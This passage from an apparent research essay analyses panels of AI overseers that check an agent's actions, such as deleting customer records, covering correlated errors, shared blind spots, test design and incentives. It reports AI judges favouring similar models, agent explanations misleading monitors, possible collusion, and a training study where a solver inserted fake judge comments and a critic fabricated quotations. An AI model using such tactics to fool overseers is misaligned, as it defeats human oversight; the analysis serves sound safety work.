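Kohli's judges are mostly models from 2025, and newer ones do not look more independent. Hossain and colleagues tested GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, from three rival companies, on 400 pairs of answers where one answer was known to be better. Each judge was right 91% to 93% of the time. Their average error correlation was 0.56, making their three votes equivalent to 1.41 independent ones, and they made the same error 7.7 times as often as they would have if their errors were independent. With so few errors to compare, the correlation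 could plausibly be from 0.42 to 0.68. On 300 comparisons from a safety dataset, the correlation was 0.60, and the majority vote was right 68% of the time, compared with 71% for the average judge.

Correlations vary with the task. *Distilling Reasoning Traces into Advisory Prompts for Software Engineering Tasks* (2026) reports an average φ between models of 0.29 when they had to work out a program's input and 0.52 when they had to write code for programming problems. An institution can't assume that 0.391, or any other published figure, describes its own panel.

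It also has to measure misses separately from false alarms. In the running example, each overseer makes about 49,950 false alarms and 100 misses per million cases. A φ computed over all the cases would depend almost entirely on the false alarms, and could be close to zero even if the overseers missed exactly the same harmful deletions.

### What average correlation leaves out

Even a φ measured only on harmful cases can mislead, because the effectiveness of the any-alarm rule depends on the joint miss rate, the share of harmful cases that every overseer misses.

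For two overseers, φ is enough to calculate it. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, write the rate at which two models both accept a false claim as

*p*₁*p*₂ + φ√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂)),

which is the definition of φ rearranged. If two overseers each miss 10% of harmful cases and φ is 0.28, they jointly miss 1% + 0.28 × 9%, or about 3.5%.

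How often two overseers miss the same case depends on each one's error rate as well as on the correlation between their errors, so a more diverse pair can still have a high joint miss rate. Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 models from five families, using simple classifiers that read each model's verdict from its internal activity. With one type of classifier, pairing models from different families lowered the average correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type, the share rose slightly. The share ranged from 0.5% to 29% across individual pairs, so the choice of pair mattered far more than whether the two models came from the same family.

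With three or more overseers, the correlations between pairs no longer determine the joint miss rate. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, proves this with an example of three systems that are each wrong half the time. Every pair is wrong together on a quarter of questions, as independent systems would be, so φ is zero for every pair. Yet all three could be wrong together on none of the questions or on a quarter of them.

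The same thing can happen with the database panel. In both panels below, each overseer misses 100 of 1,000 harmful deletions and every pair has a φ of 0.28, so both have about 1.9 effective votes.

| Overseers that miss the deletion | Panel A, deletions per 1,000 | Panel B, deletions per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 805 | 770 |
| One | 90 | 195 |
| Two | 105 | 0 |
| All three | 0 | 35 |

Panel B misses 35 cases under either rule. Panel A misses none under the any-alarm rule but 105 under the majority rule, which is worse than a single overseer. A company that knew only the average correlation could not tell which panel it had or which rule suited it.

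Hossain and colleagues found that when errors among ten judges were concentrated in a smaller group, the measured average correlation could fall while the majority vote became less reliable.

Panel A is contrived because its third overseer always catches what the other two miss. Chen's measurements suggest that real models are more like panel B. Chen gave 330 competition mathematics problems to 67 models from 21 providers, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. All 67 models failed the same 17 problems, or 5.2% of the set.

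To predict joint failures from the pairwise correlations, Chen assumed that whether a model fails a problem depends on chance and on the problem's hidden difficulty, which follows a bell curve and affects every model. Chen set the strength of this shared factor to match how often pairs of models failed together. This predicted that all 67 models would fail on 2.1% of problems. Giving each pair its own correlation raised the prediction to 2.3%. The prediction was accurate for pairs but underestimated joint failures by more as the group grew, as expected if there is a small set of problems that every model fails, however many models there are.

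The estimated joint failure rate of 5.2% is based on only 17 joint failures. Its 95% confidence interval runs from 3.0% to 8.1%, so the true rate could be anywhere from slightly above the predicted rate to nearly four times that rate. An error in the answer key would also make all 67 models appear to fail, and a few such errors among the 17 would noticeably change the estimate. Chen excluded "thinking" models, which reason at length before they answer and usually do better at mathematics, so the 5.2% is not an estimate for the strongest systems available. A panel of any three of the 67 models would fail together at least as often as all 67 did.

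The format of the questions made a large difference. Each of 130 multiple-choice science questions was answered correctly by at least one of 52 models. With four options, at least one of several dozen models will usually pick the right one, if only by luck. Chen then removed the options from questions in the same set and gave them to 18 models, which all failed on 10 of 79. On difficult programming problems, 18 models all failed on 5 of 63, or 7.9%.

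An overseer that can only approve a case or raise an alarm can catch some harmful deletions by guessing, but guessing also stops the same proportion of harmless ones. A low joint miss rate achieved this way is therefore of little use.

Kim and colleagues found a similar pattern in a simulated job market, where 20 employers each used a randomly chosen model to rank applicants and interviewed the top quarter. About 20% of applicants received no interview, compared with the roughly 0.3% expected if the rankings had been unrelated. Some of them were presumably poor candidates whom every employer was right to reject, so not all of the 20% is shared error.

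### The database panel with a shared blind spot

Chen's paper includes a simple formula for a panel with a common blind spot. If every overseer misses a share *s* of harmful cases, and each independently misses a share *r* of the rest, the joint miss rate for *n* overseers is

*s* + (1 − *s*)*r*ⁿ.

Suppose 3% of harmful deletions are invisible to all three database overseers, and each overseer misses 10% of harmful deletions overall. Then *s* is 0.03, and *r*, each overseer's miss rate on the remaining deletions, must be about 0.072. The joint miss rate is 0.03 + 0.97 × 0.072³, or about 3.04%.

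| Rule | Missed of 1,000 if errors are independent | Missed of 1,000 with a 3% shared blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| One overseer alone | 100 | 100 |
| Any alarm stops the case | 1 | about 30 |
| A majority stops it | 28 | about 44 |
| Only a unanimous panel stops it | 271 | about 225 |

Misses under the any-alarm rule rise from 1 to about 30, although each overseer is as accurate as before. The panel now catches 70% of what a single overseer would miss, down from 99%, though that may well still be worth having. The unanimous rule improves, because overseers that miss the same cases also catch more of the same cases.

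A fourth overseer with the same blind spot would prevent only about one more miss per 3,000 harmful deletions, because almost all of the remaining misses come from that blind spot.

The blind spot can also change which combining rule is best. With independent errors, switching from the majority rule to the any-alarm rule adds about 5,000 false alarms for each extra harmful deletion caught. With the blind spot, it adds about 9,600, because the any-alarm rule catches only 14 more harmful deletions than the majority rule. If each false alarm costs $10, the any-alarm rule is worth using only when a harmful deletion costs more than about $96,000, up from $50,000 with independent errors.

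A 3% blind spot is not an especially pessimistic assumption, since it gives the three overseers a φ of 0.28. The ten judges that Hossain and colleagues built from small open models had a lower average, 0.21, but Kohli's nine judges averaged 0.33 to 0.39 across the three datasets, and the three leading judges averaged 0.56. If the overseers had a φ of 0.56, and a common blind spot caused it, the panel would miss about 59 harmful deletions in 1,000. Nobody could identify those cases from the panel's verdicts, because all three overseers would have approved each deletion.

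### From exam questions to an agent's actions

Most of this evidence comes from exams, labelling tasks and comparisons between two answers. Watching an agent that is about to delete 40,000 records is a different task, and there are reasons to expect it to be harder.

An agent's mistakes determine which harmful cases reach the panel. An honest agent proposes a wrongful deletion only when it has mistaken live accounts for duplicates. If the overseers learned from similar data, the features that misled the agent may mislead them too, and a miss rate measured on randomly chosen deletions would be too low. Kim and colleagues saw this effect when they used one model's answers to grade other models' answers. The judge overrated weaker models because it marked their wrong answers as right whenever it had made the same mistake, and the inflation was especially large for models from its own company.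 Gorbett and colleagues note that their models judged fixed claims, and that errors may correlate more when one model checks what another has written.

Oversight can also be easier than an exam, since an overseer may have records and logs to check instead of relying on memory. How much this helps depends on what the principal lets the overseers see. *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (Ghafouri, 2026) tested six judges on agents that look up test results and propose orders in a simulated hospital record system. This is much closer to real oversight than an exam is. Ghafouri made 416 faulty copies of correct agent runs and some scripted ones, each with one error, such as the wrong patient, a dose ten times too high or a skipped laboratory check. Ghafouri then tested whether the judges flagged a faulty run more often than its correct original.

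When the judges saw only the task and the agent's final answer, they flagged 56% of the correct runs. If an error left the final answer unchanged, they were no more likely to flag the faulty run, because it looked identical to the correct one. A judge given only this information can't tell the two apart, whichever company built it. When the judges could also see the agent's actions and the data that the record system returned, they flagged only 7% of the correct runs, and they flagged these faulty runs 81 percentage points more often.

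Showing the judges the agent's reasoning as well did not improve their overall performance, and it lowered their detection of misreported clinical values by 18 points. The three database overseers all read the agent's stated reason for the deletion, so one plausible but false explanation could mislead all three.

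## Choosing systems that fail differently and testing whether they do

A company that wants to avoid shared blind spots can try to pick overseers that differ. Software engineers have tried something similar since the late 1970s with N-version programming, in which teams independently write programs from the same specification. A majority vote then decides the output, as it did for von Neumann's machines. The method assumes that people who work separately will make different mistakes.

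Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested whether programs written independently also fail independently. Twenty-seven students at two universities each wrote a program that reads radar data and decides whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. After each program had passed 200 trial inputs, the researchers ran all 27 on a million random inputs and compared the outputs with those of a program they trusted. Six programs never failed, and the average program failed on 0.07% of inputs. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, about ten times as many as independent failures would have produced. On two inputs, eight of the 27 failed.

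All the shared faults in Knight and Leveson's preliminary analysis involved programs from both universities. One arose because more than one programmer forgot that three points lie on a straight line if the angle between them is 180 degrees, not only if it is 0. The researchers suggested that some parts of a problem are hard for everyone, or that testing removes the unusual faults and leaves the common ones. If testing does have that effect, the same may happen with AI models, since developers fix the failures their tests reveal and many use similar tests.

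Voting still helped a great deal. Knight and Leveson later reported, in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, that three versions voting together failed on about 40 inputs per million, compared with about 700 for a single version. If the versions had failed independently, at the same individual rates, voting would have failed on about one input per million. Critics led by Algirdas Avizienis, a pioneer of the method, had argued that a more disciplined development process would have removed most of the faults. Knight and Leveson answered that a NASA experiment had also ruled out independent failures, even though its 20 programs were developed using a process much like that of Avizienis's group.

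In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents instead of students. They used five agent systems, including Claude Code and OpenAI Codex, with 23 models and three programming languages. Of 69 attempts, 48 produced a program that passed the 200 trial inputs, and 27 of those programs never failed on the million test inputs that followed. At least two programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with about 115 expected if failures were independent. Most of the faulty programs contained the same mistake. To check whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, they calculated the circle that passes through all three, which is larger than necessary if the points form a long, flat triangle.

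A majority vote among three of these programs cut the average number of failures from 387 per million to 131. Much of this reduction came from outvoting one very bad program, which accounted for more than half of all the individual failures and would lose the vote to any two good ones. Voting removed the faults unique to one program but not the shared fault, so the worst trios still failed 419 times, roughly as often as a typical faulty program did alone.

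### Ways to make overseers differ

Design diversity is the engineering term for using different designs to do the same job. Downer describes two ways to get it. A manufacturer can leave separate teams alone and hope that their designs diverge, or it can force them apart, for example by making them use different programming languages. Using overseers from three AI developers mostly follows the first approach, which lowered the correlation between errors only slightly among Kohli's nine judges.

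Deliberately making programs different did not work much better for Ron and colleagues. Of the 158 pairs of faulty programs they could compare from different agent systems, 87 (55%) failed on exactly the same inputs, compared with 65% of pairs from the same system. The figure for pairs written in different programming languages was also 55%. An agent system supplies the tools and instructions a model works with, so this is some evidence that giving overseers different tools won't be enough if they misunderstand the task in the same way.

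A more drastic option is to add an overseer that isn't a language model. The company could write a short program that holds any deletion that includes an account someone has logged into in the past month. The program shares no training data with the other overseers, but it catches only the harm its author thought of.

The company could also show each overseer different evidence, which engineers call functional diversity. Downer gives the example of aircraft that measure altitude by air pressure, radar and GPS. In the database case, one overseer might read the sample of records and another the login history of all 40,000 accounts, while a third might compare the accounts with recent invoices. A misleading sample would then fool only one of them. This is probably the most promising way to make overseers differ, because many of the shared errors in AI panels arise when every member sees the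 same incomplete or misleading material. Kohli, Chen and Hossain and colleagues all gave their models identical questions, so their results can't show how much varying the evidence would help.

Separate evidence doesn't guarantee independence either. Downer points out that extremes of temperature tend to come with extremes of pressure, so an instrument that measures temperature and one that measures pressure can still fail together. Similarly, logins and invoices might both be missing for customers the company acquired with another business. An overseer that sees only invoices also has less information than one that sees everything.

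Two systems cannot differ in every respect, and Downer objects to design diversity because somebody has to decide which differences matter. Engines from two manufacturers may have very different parts, but if both manufacturers planned for birds of up to 4 pounds, a 20-pound swan will threaten both engines.

### Measuring similarity

A principal can measure how alike two models are instead of guessing from their makers' names. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, propose a score called CAPA, for Chance Adjusted Probabilistic Agreement:

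κ = (*a* − *e*) / (1 − *e*).

Here *a* is how often the two models agree, and *e* is how often they would agree if they were equally accurate but otherwise unrelated. For multiple-choice questions with *k* options,

*e* = *c*₁*c*₂ + (1 − *c*₁)(1 − *c*₂) / (*k* − 1),

where *c*₁ and *c*₂ are the average probabilities that the models give to the correct option. Two models that are each right 90% of the time on four-option questions would agree on about 81.3% of them by chance. If they actually agree on 88%, κ is 0.36. A score of 0 means no more agreement than chance, and 1 means complete agreement.

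Unlike φ, the correlation between two overseers' errors, CAPA counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement. It also uses the models' probabilities where available, so a model that is 51% sure of an answer counts as close to one that is 49% sure. CAPA equals φ when two equally accurate overseers can only approve or object and report no probabilities.

Goel and colleagues used the score to test whether AI judges favour models that resemble them. Nine judges marked free-text answers from 39 models as right or wrong, without seeing the correct answers. The more similar a model was to the judge, the more of its answers the judge accepted (average correlation 0.84). Some of this is legitimate, because good judges resemble good models, whose answers are more often right. But the correlation remained for every judge after the researchers controlled for accuracy, ranging from 0.35 to 0.65.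 One Qwen judge accepted 71% of a small Qwen model's answers and 67% of a larger Llama model's, although the Llama model was more accurate (51% against 41% on the multiple-choice version of the questions).

The overseers on a panel should therefore differ from the agent they check as well as from one another. Excluding the agent's own model isn't enough, because the bias extends to similar models from other companies.

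CAPA needs questions with known answers. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) measures similarity between models without such questions. It uses file compression, which saves space by exploiting repeated patterns, so two texts with similar phrasing and structure take up less space compressed together than separately. Tieman and Markou compressed pairs of answers that 38 models had given to 100 open-ended prompts. They then repeated this with each answer's characters shuffled, and used the result to remove similarity that came only from the answers' length and which characters they contained.

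Pairs that were less alike on this measure also shared fewer wrong answers on ten unrelated benchmarks, even among pairs with similar accuracy and answers of similar meaning. The average correlation was a modest −0.22. Tieman and Markou then picked the 200 most diverse of the 501,942 possible five-model panels and compared them with other panels of about the same accuracy. A panel gave an answer only if at least three members agreed on it.

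| Per 100 questions | Diverse panels | Comparison panels |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 72.4 | 71.6 |
| Wrong answers | 11.4 | 12.7 |
| No majority | 16.2 | 15.7 |

Removing one wrong answer in ten is worthwhile when it takes only some preliminary testing. For a panel that stops a case on any alarm, though, how often all five members were wrong matters more. Such failures fell by only 0.39 questions per 100, with an uncertainty range of 0.05 to 0.72. Tieman and Markou think the gains are modest partly because models from 20 different providers offer so little diversity.

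*A Jury, Not an Electorate* (Rozza, Mambelli and colleagues, 2026) gives a reason to doubt the simpler approach of choosing models by ancestry. Nine small open models answered 1,560 questions. When two models from the same training lineage were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 42.0% of the time, compared with 43.9% for models from different lineages. Both figures were 10 to 12 percentage points higher than independent errors would have produced, so the errors were related, but lineage did not predict which models would share them.

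This conflicts less with Tieman and Markou than it seems to. Their measure is based on how models behave, whereas lineage describes how developers made them, and behaviour may predict shared errors even when ancestry doesn't. All nine of Rozza and colleagues' models were also far smaller than any a company would likely choose as an overseer. The practical advice from both papers is much the same, which is to test the candidates and treat the family name as weak evidence. Models built on the same base are an exception, since they can be almost identical.

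### A varied panel or a strong one

Kim et al. and Goel et al. both found that the most capable models tend to make the most similar mistakes. A principal that insists on variety may therefore have to accept weaker overseers. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much weaker they are and on the rule for combining their judgments.

Suppose the company wants to add a second overseer to one that misses 10% of harmful deletions. The formula for two overseers' joint miss rate gives these results.

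| Candidate for the second place | Its own miss rate | φ with the existing overseer | Share that both miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong but similar | 10% | 0.56 | 6.0% |
| Weaker and less similar | 20% | 0.20 | 4.4% |
| Much weaker and less similar | 40% | 0.20 | 6.9% |
| Very weak but independent | 60% | 0 | 6.0% |

If either overseer can stop a deletion, the candidate that misses 20% is better than the one that misses 10%. Even a candidate that misses 60% does as well as the one that misses 10% if its misses are independent of the existing overseer's. But the company shouldn't give that last row much weight, because a program that flagged 40% of all deletions at random would do just as well.

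A weak member does much more harm under majority voting. If three independent overseers each miss 10% of harmful deletions, the panel misses 2.8%. If one of them misses 40% instead, the panel misses 8.2%, which is hardly better than one good overseer alone.

Rozza and colleagues' panel shows how bad this can get. Their nine models ranged in accuracy from 24% to 75%, and a simple majority vote was right 63% of the time, 12 points worse than the best member. Their remedy was to weight the votes. If a voter is right with probability *π* on a question with two possible answers, and voters err independently, the best weight is

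log(*π* / (1 − *π*)).

Under this formula, an overseer that is right 90% of the time outweighs five that are right 60% of the time, but not six. Rozza and colleagues estimated each model's reliability from how the models agreed and disagreed, without using the correct answers. They also sampled each model eight times to measure its confidence. The weighted panel was right 76.9% of the time, about 2 percentage points more than its best member.

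Most of that gain came from school mathematics problems. The best model overall solved only 57.5% of them, while a model that answered 41% of all the questions correctly solved 74.2%. An overseer that is weak overall can therefore be worth including if it is strong where the others are weak. The company might accept a mediocre overseer that is unusually good at spotting live accounts.

Weights based only on agreement need care, because models that share errors agree with one another and can look reliable. Rozza and colleagues' method assigned an average confidence of 99% to answers that were right 77% of the time, partly because it counted eight samples from one model as eight separate pieces of evidence. A principal that can get some cases with known answers should use them.

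### A test with planted cases

The most direct way to test a panel is to give it harmful cases on purpose and count how many it approves. The company could take past deletions it knows were harmless and swap live accounts into some of them. It should also include mistakes its own agent has made, since the overseers will face those cases. Mixing in untouched deletions would measure false alarms. The overseers should receive all the cases in the same form as ordinary requests, and the software has to block the planted deletions whatever the panel decides.

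The company then has to record every overseer's verdict on every case, not only the panel's final decision. Without these verdicts, it can't tell whether a miss was shared or whether a different combining rule would have caught it. Suppose a test with 300 harmful and 300 harmless deletions gives these results.

| | Harmful deletions missed, of 300 | Harmless deletions stopped, of 300 |
|---|---|---|
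| Overseer A | 24 | 12 |
| Overseer B | 30 | 15 |
| Overseer C | 36 | 18 |
| Panel, any alarm stops the deletion | 9 | 38 |
| Panel, a majority stops it | 20 | 6 |

All three overseers missed the same deletion nine times in 300. If their errors were independent, this would happen about 0.3 times on average, so the company has found a shared weakness and should read those nine cases to see what they have in common. The joint miss rate is 3%, although with so few misses the true rate could be from about 1.4% to 5.6%.

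Under the any-alarm rule, a panel can never miss more harmful deletions than its best member does, because that member's alarm is enough to stop a case. A reduction from 24 misses to 9 therefore doesn't prove that the panel is worth having, and the panel also stopped 26 more harmless deletions than overseer A did. A fairer comparison would adjust A's instructions or threshold until it also stopped about 38 harmless deletions. If A then missed 9 or fewer harmful ones, the company could drop B and C.

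Luck also affects which overseer scores best. A principal that picks the best of three overseers on a set of cases and then reports that overseer's score on the same cases will slightly overrate it. Rozza and colleagues avoided this by choosing the best model on half of their questions and scoring it on the other half.

A test with no joint misses is harder to interpret than one with some. If the true joint miss rate is *q*, the chance of seeing no joint misses in *n* cases is (1 − *q*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for *q* gives about 3/*n*, the highest rate still reasonably compatible with a perfect result.

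| Harmful cases tested, with no joint misses | Highest plausible joint miss rate (95% confidence) |
|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% |

A perfect score on 300 cases therefore shows only that the joint miss rate is probably below 1%. To confirm the 0.1% rate expected if three overseers with 10% miss rates fail independently, the company needs about 3,000 harmful cases with no joint misses. A single joint miss raises the requirement to about 4,700. The panel is also unlikely to pass unless its true rate is well below 0.1%. A panel with a true rate of exactly 0.1% would get through 3,000 cases without a joint miss only 5% of the time, compared with 74% for a panel with a true rate of 0.01%.

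Small tests are much better at exposing a bad panel than at confirming a good one. If the overseers all miss the same 3% of cases, a test of 100 cases will reveal at least one joint miss about 95% of the time. It makes sense to start with about 100 cases and collect thousands only if the panel passes.

These figures depend on the planted cases being a random sample of the harmful cases the panel will meet. The company would learn little more from three hundred variations on ten basic mistakes than from ten cases. Knight and Leveson generated their million inputs to match what people at Boeing considered realistic use. Nobody has an equally good description of the ways an AI agent might damage a customer database, and a test can't include kinds of harm its designers didn't think of.

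### What multiplication cannot prove

Testing an AI panel on thousands of samples is inconvenient, but the equivalent test for an airliner is impossible. The US Federal Aviation Administration requires that a safety-critical part fail no more than once in a billion hours. To show this directly, a manufacturer would have to run the part for three billion hours, or about 340,000 years, without a failure.

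Downer argues that engineers use redundancy to get around this limit as well as to make aircraft safer. Suppose two parts each have a 1 in 32,000 chance of failing in any hour, and either can do the job alone. Establishing that rate would take about 11 years of failure-free running on each part, or less if the manufacturer tests many copies at once. Multiplying the two probabilities then gives one joint failure in about a billion hours, a level of reliability that no laboratory could observe.

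But it works only if the parts fail independently, and checking this means testing them together and counting how often both fail, which would again take three billion hours. Redundancy therefore lets engineers avoid an impossible test only if they assume something that they would need the same test to confirm. Butler and Finelli drew the same conclusion about separately written programs in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*. They held that no experiment could justify assuming independence at such extreme reliability, and that the other arguments for it were too weak for engineers to take it for granted.

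The company with the database could take the same shortcut. If each of three overseers catches all 30 planted deletions, each one's miss rate is probably below 10%, and multiplying the three rates gives a joint miss rate below 0.1%. A direct test would need 3,000 cases to support that figure. But if the overseers shared a 3% blind spot and were otherwise perfect, they would still have a 40% chance of catching all 30, and their joint miss rate would be 3%, at least thirty times the calculated rate.

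According to Downer, regulators rely less on these calculations than they appear to, because new aircraft closely resemble older ones with long service records. He doesn't conclude that redundancy is useless or that airliners are unsafe. Safety assessments of a technology without such a history depend more on the calculations. AI overseers have short records, and part of a panel's record stops applying whenever a developer replaces one of the models.

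## What rivalry adds to duplication

A second overseer can help the company with the database in two ways. It can act as a spare, catching some of the harmful deletions that the first overseer misses, while the first works as it would alone. Or it can compete with the first overseer and so change how the first works. Every calculation so far has treated the second overseer as a spare.

The company could measure what rivalry adds by repeating the test with planted cases, this time with a competitor that could expose overseer A's mistakes. In the original test, A missed 24 of 300 harmful deletions. If it missed only 15 in the repeat, rivalry would account for nine extra catches, even if the competitor never caught anything that A had missed. If A still missed 24, the competitor would serve only as a backup. A might also do worse, because competition can reward the wrong behaviour.

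### Three transit systems

The political scientist Jonathan Bendor compared public transport in three American regions for *Redundancy in Public Transit* (1980), the research behind his 1985 book *Parallel Systems*. He expected overlapping operators to provide more reliable service and competing planners to search harder for alternatives.

In the San Francisco Bay Area, a bus agency and a separate rapid rail district ran overlapping services. The bus agency had two long strikes, and the rail district had mechanical trouble and labour disputes. But the two organisations were almost completely independent, so a failure at one did not impair the other, and together they were more reliable than either was alone. This is good evidence for having a spare but little evidence about the effect of rivalry, because the trains could have carried people through a bus strike whether or not the rail district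 was competing with the buses for passengers.

In Washington, D.C., a single organisation ran both the buses and the trains. It was more reliable than Bendor expected, largely because its technical design was conservative. A principal can therefore get some reliability by building one system cautiously instead of paying for two. But Washington's managers gave the old and ailing bus system too little support and attention. Managers who run both a main system and its backup have to divide their time between them, whereas a separate bus agency has only buses to look after. The company with the database could have the same problem if it bought all three overseers from one supplier, which might keep improving its best model and neglect the other two.

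The Minneapolis–St. Paul case concerned planning, with several organisations competing to design the region's transit. The hoped-for benefit was a wider search for alternatives, which a spare planner can't provide if it produces the same plan as the first. Of the three cases, this one bears most directly on rivalry, but it is also the hardest to interpret because the other two concerned operations, so the study had no region with a single planner to compare it with.

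### Ting's principal and agents

Landau's argument and the formulas for spare parts treat each unit's behaviour as fixed. In *A Strategic Theory of Bureaucratic Redundancy* (2003), Michael Ting, also a political scientist, objected that agencies choose what to do and may choose differently when another agency has the same job. He built a game-theoretic model to work out what each agency would do when it takes the others' choices into account.

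In Ting's model, the principal first decides how many agents will handle a task. The agents, each with its own policy preferences that may be opposed to the principal's, then choose their policies or how much effort to put in. Ting found that redundancy can help a principal whose agents don't share its aims, but that it helps less if even one agent's preferences are fairly close to the principal's. In that case, several agents can achieve less than one would.

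An example much simpler than Ting's model shows how redundancy can help against unwilling agents. Suppose an agency dislikes a new programme and can obstruct it, but obstructing has some downside for the agency. If it is the only agency with the job, obstruction stops the programme and may be worth the downside. If two agencies have the job and either can deliver the programme, obstruction works only when both obstruct, so an agency that expects the other to deliver has no reason to obstruct.

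For example, suppose the programme's success is worth −0.9 to each agency, and obstructing with probability *o* lowers an agency's payoff by *o*²/2. An agency on its own does best by setting *o* to 0.9, so the programme fails 90% of the time. With two agencies, each does best by setting its probability to 0.9 times the other's. Both conditions can hold only if both probabilities are zero, so neither agency obstructs and the programme always succeeds.

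The principal gains nothing from a second agency if one of the two already wants the programme, because that agency would deliver it alone. The benefit also disappears if both agencies are unwilling and can agree to obstruct together, since both would then be better off. The AI researcher Eric Drexler has proposed conditions meant to prevent such collusion among AI systems.

### How two careful overseers can do worse than one

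The harm from adding agents comes from free-riding, in which each agent makes less effort because it benefits from the others' work. Suppose an overseer values each caught harmful deletion at *b*, whichever agent catches it. Catching a share *e* of the deletions takes resources, perhaps computing time, that the overseer values at *e*²/2. If it works alone, its net benefit is *be* − *e*²/2, which is greatest when *e* equals *b*.

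Now add a second overseer that catches a share *e*₂. The first overseer's effort makes a difference only when the second misses, which happens with probability 1 − *e*₂, so its best choice falls to

*e*₁ = *b*(1 − *e*₂).

If both overseers value a catch equally, each settles at *b*/(1 + *b*). The table compares overseers that place a high value on catching harmful deletions (*b* = 0.9) with overseers that place a low value on it (*b* = 0.3).

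| Panel | Share each overseer catches | Share that at least one catches |
|---|---|---|
| One that cares a lot | 90% | 90% |
| Two that care a lot | 47% each | 72% |
| One that cares a lot and one that cares a little | 86% and 4% | 87% |
| One that cares a little | 30% | 30% |
| Two that care a little | 23% each | 41% |

Two overseers that care a lot catch fewer harmful deletions than one, because each has a lot of effort to withdraw. The company would need 22 of them to do better than with one. Overseers that care only a little have less effort to withdraw, so adding a second still helps. In this example, a second equally motivated overseer is worth having only if *b* is below about 0.62.

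The overseers' errors are independent in this example, so none of this comes from a shared blind spot. A company that measured two careful overseers separately would find that each missed 10%. Multiplying the two rates, it would expect the pair to miss 1%, but the pair would actually miss 28%.

Experiments on AI teams are needed to determine whether AI overseers reduce their effort in this way. There is no obvious reason a language model would save computing time unless its training or instructions encourage it to. But developers train models to answer briefly and with little computation, which could have the same effect.

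Ting also found that a principal may not need redundancy if it can take the job away from an agent. A company can replace an overseer much more easily than a government can abolish an agency. The threat of replacement would presumably influence the overseer's developer, which stands to lose a customer, but not necessarily the model.

### What would make AI systems compete

Competition between developers can improve the next version of a model, but it gives the installed version no reason to outdo its rivals. Developers will mostly improve what customers notice. Customers notice false alarms more easily than misses, so competition could favour overseers that rarely object.

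Rewards can make the models themselves compete, but the effect depends heavily on how the rewards are designed. Suppose two overseers have *b* = 0.9, but *b* is now a payment that the company controls.

| What the company pays for | Share each overseer catches | Share that at least one catches |
|---|---|---|
| Any catch by the panel, paid to both | 47% | 72% |
| Only a catch that the other overseer missed | 47% | 72% |
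| Each overseer's own catches, whatever the other does | 90% | 99% |
| A catch that the other missed, with an equal fine for the one that missed it | 90% | 99% |

Paying only for what the other overseer missed sounds competitive, but it produces exactly as much effort as a shared reward. In both cases, an overseer's work pays off only when the other fails. The fine in the last row changes this. An overseer now has a reason to work when its rival is likely to fail, because it can win the payment, and also when its rival is likely to succeed, because it can avoid the fine. Its expected payment is

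*be*₁(1 − *e*₂) − *be*₂(1 − *e*₁) = *b*(*e*₁ − *e*₂),

so each extra catch is worth *b* whatever the rival does.

Rewarding each overseer separately is simpler and works just as well in this example. But both methods require the company to find out which deletions were harmful. The best argument for opposed rewards may be that they help it do so. An overseer rewarded for exposing a mistake has a reason to look for evidence and present it, while an ordinary overseer might only return a verdict.

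### Paying for faults can produce invented ones

An overseer that earns a reward for every successful objection will also profit from false ones, if it can get them accepted. Suppose the company pays 1 when its arbiter upholds an objection and charges a fine of *k* when the arbiter rejects it. An objection is then worth making whenever its chance of success is above

*k* / (1 + *k*).

Without a fine for failed objections, any objection with some chance of success is worth making. If the fine equals the reward, an objection is worth making only if it has a better than even chance. But a large fine also discourages honest doubts. If a wrongful deletion costs $50,000 and a false alarm costs $10, the company wants to hear about any deletion with more than about a 1 in 5,000 chance of being harmful. The fine then has to be about one five-thousandth of the reward. At that level, inventing a fault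 is profitable if the arbiter would believe it more than about once in 5,000 times. The panels that guard the most valuable records would therefore have the most trouble with invented faults, unless their arbiters were very hard to fool.

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind saw something like this in training (*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, 2026). They trained a Gemini model to solve competition mathematics problems, with a weaker Gemini model as judge. In one version, the solver worked alone and earned a reward when the judge accepted its answer. In the other, a critic argued against the solution before the judge decided. The judge voted eight times on each answer. The solver's reward was the share of votes it received, and the critic's was the remaining share. The solver and the critic were the same model in different roles, so they were rivals only in their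 rewards.

The solver without a critic learned to fool the judge by inserting comments written as if they came from the judge or the critic. About 90% of its answers contained them by 30% of the way through training, and its rewards kept rising while its accuracy fell. With a critic, accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without one and 77.3% for a model trained on the correct answers. That gain is small, but accuracy with the critic also stayed near its peak, which matters more because a developer without correct answers can't tell when to stop training.

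Some of the best evidence that rivalry adds something a spare doesn't comes from preliminary experiments by Kenton and colleagues, in which using critics that didn't learn during training worked no better than having no critic at all. They concluded that the critic has to train alongside the solver. A solver can learn to get past a critic that stays the same, just as it learned to get past the judge.

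The critic's own behaviour was less encouraging. In one version of the experiment, it was instructed to confirm correct solutions and object only to serious flaws. Early in training it often conceded that a solution was right, but late in training it rarely did, and it behaved the same way as a critic instructed to attack. It learned to complain about skipped steps and about ambiguous wording in the problem. The instruction to be honest made no lasting difference because the critic was rewarded only for winning.

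When the researchers weakened the judge by removing its private reasoning and limiting it to fewer than fifty words, the critic made up quotations, falsely accused the solver of misreading the problem, and put its claims in bold or capital letters. These tactics easily swayed the judge. Letting the solver reply to the critic restored much of the lost accuracy. Even with the ordinary judge, the critic won almost every exchange until the researchers limited how much it could write. Limits of up to 150 words worked but left less room to explain a subtle error.

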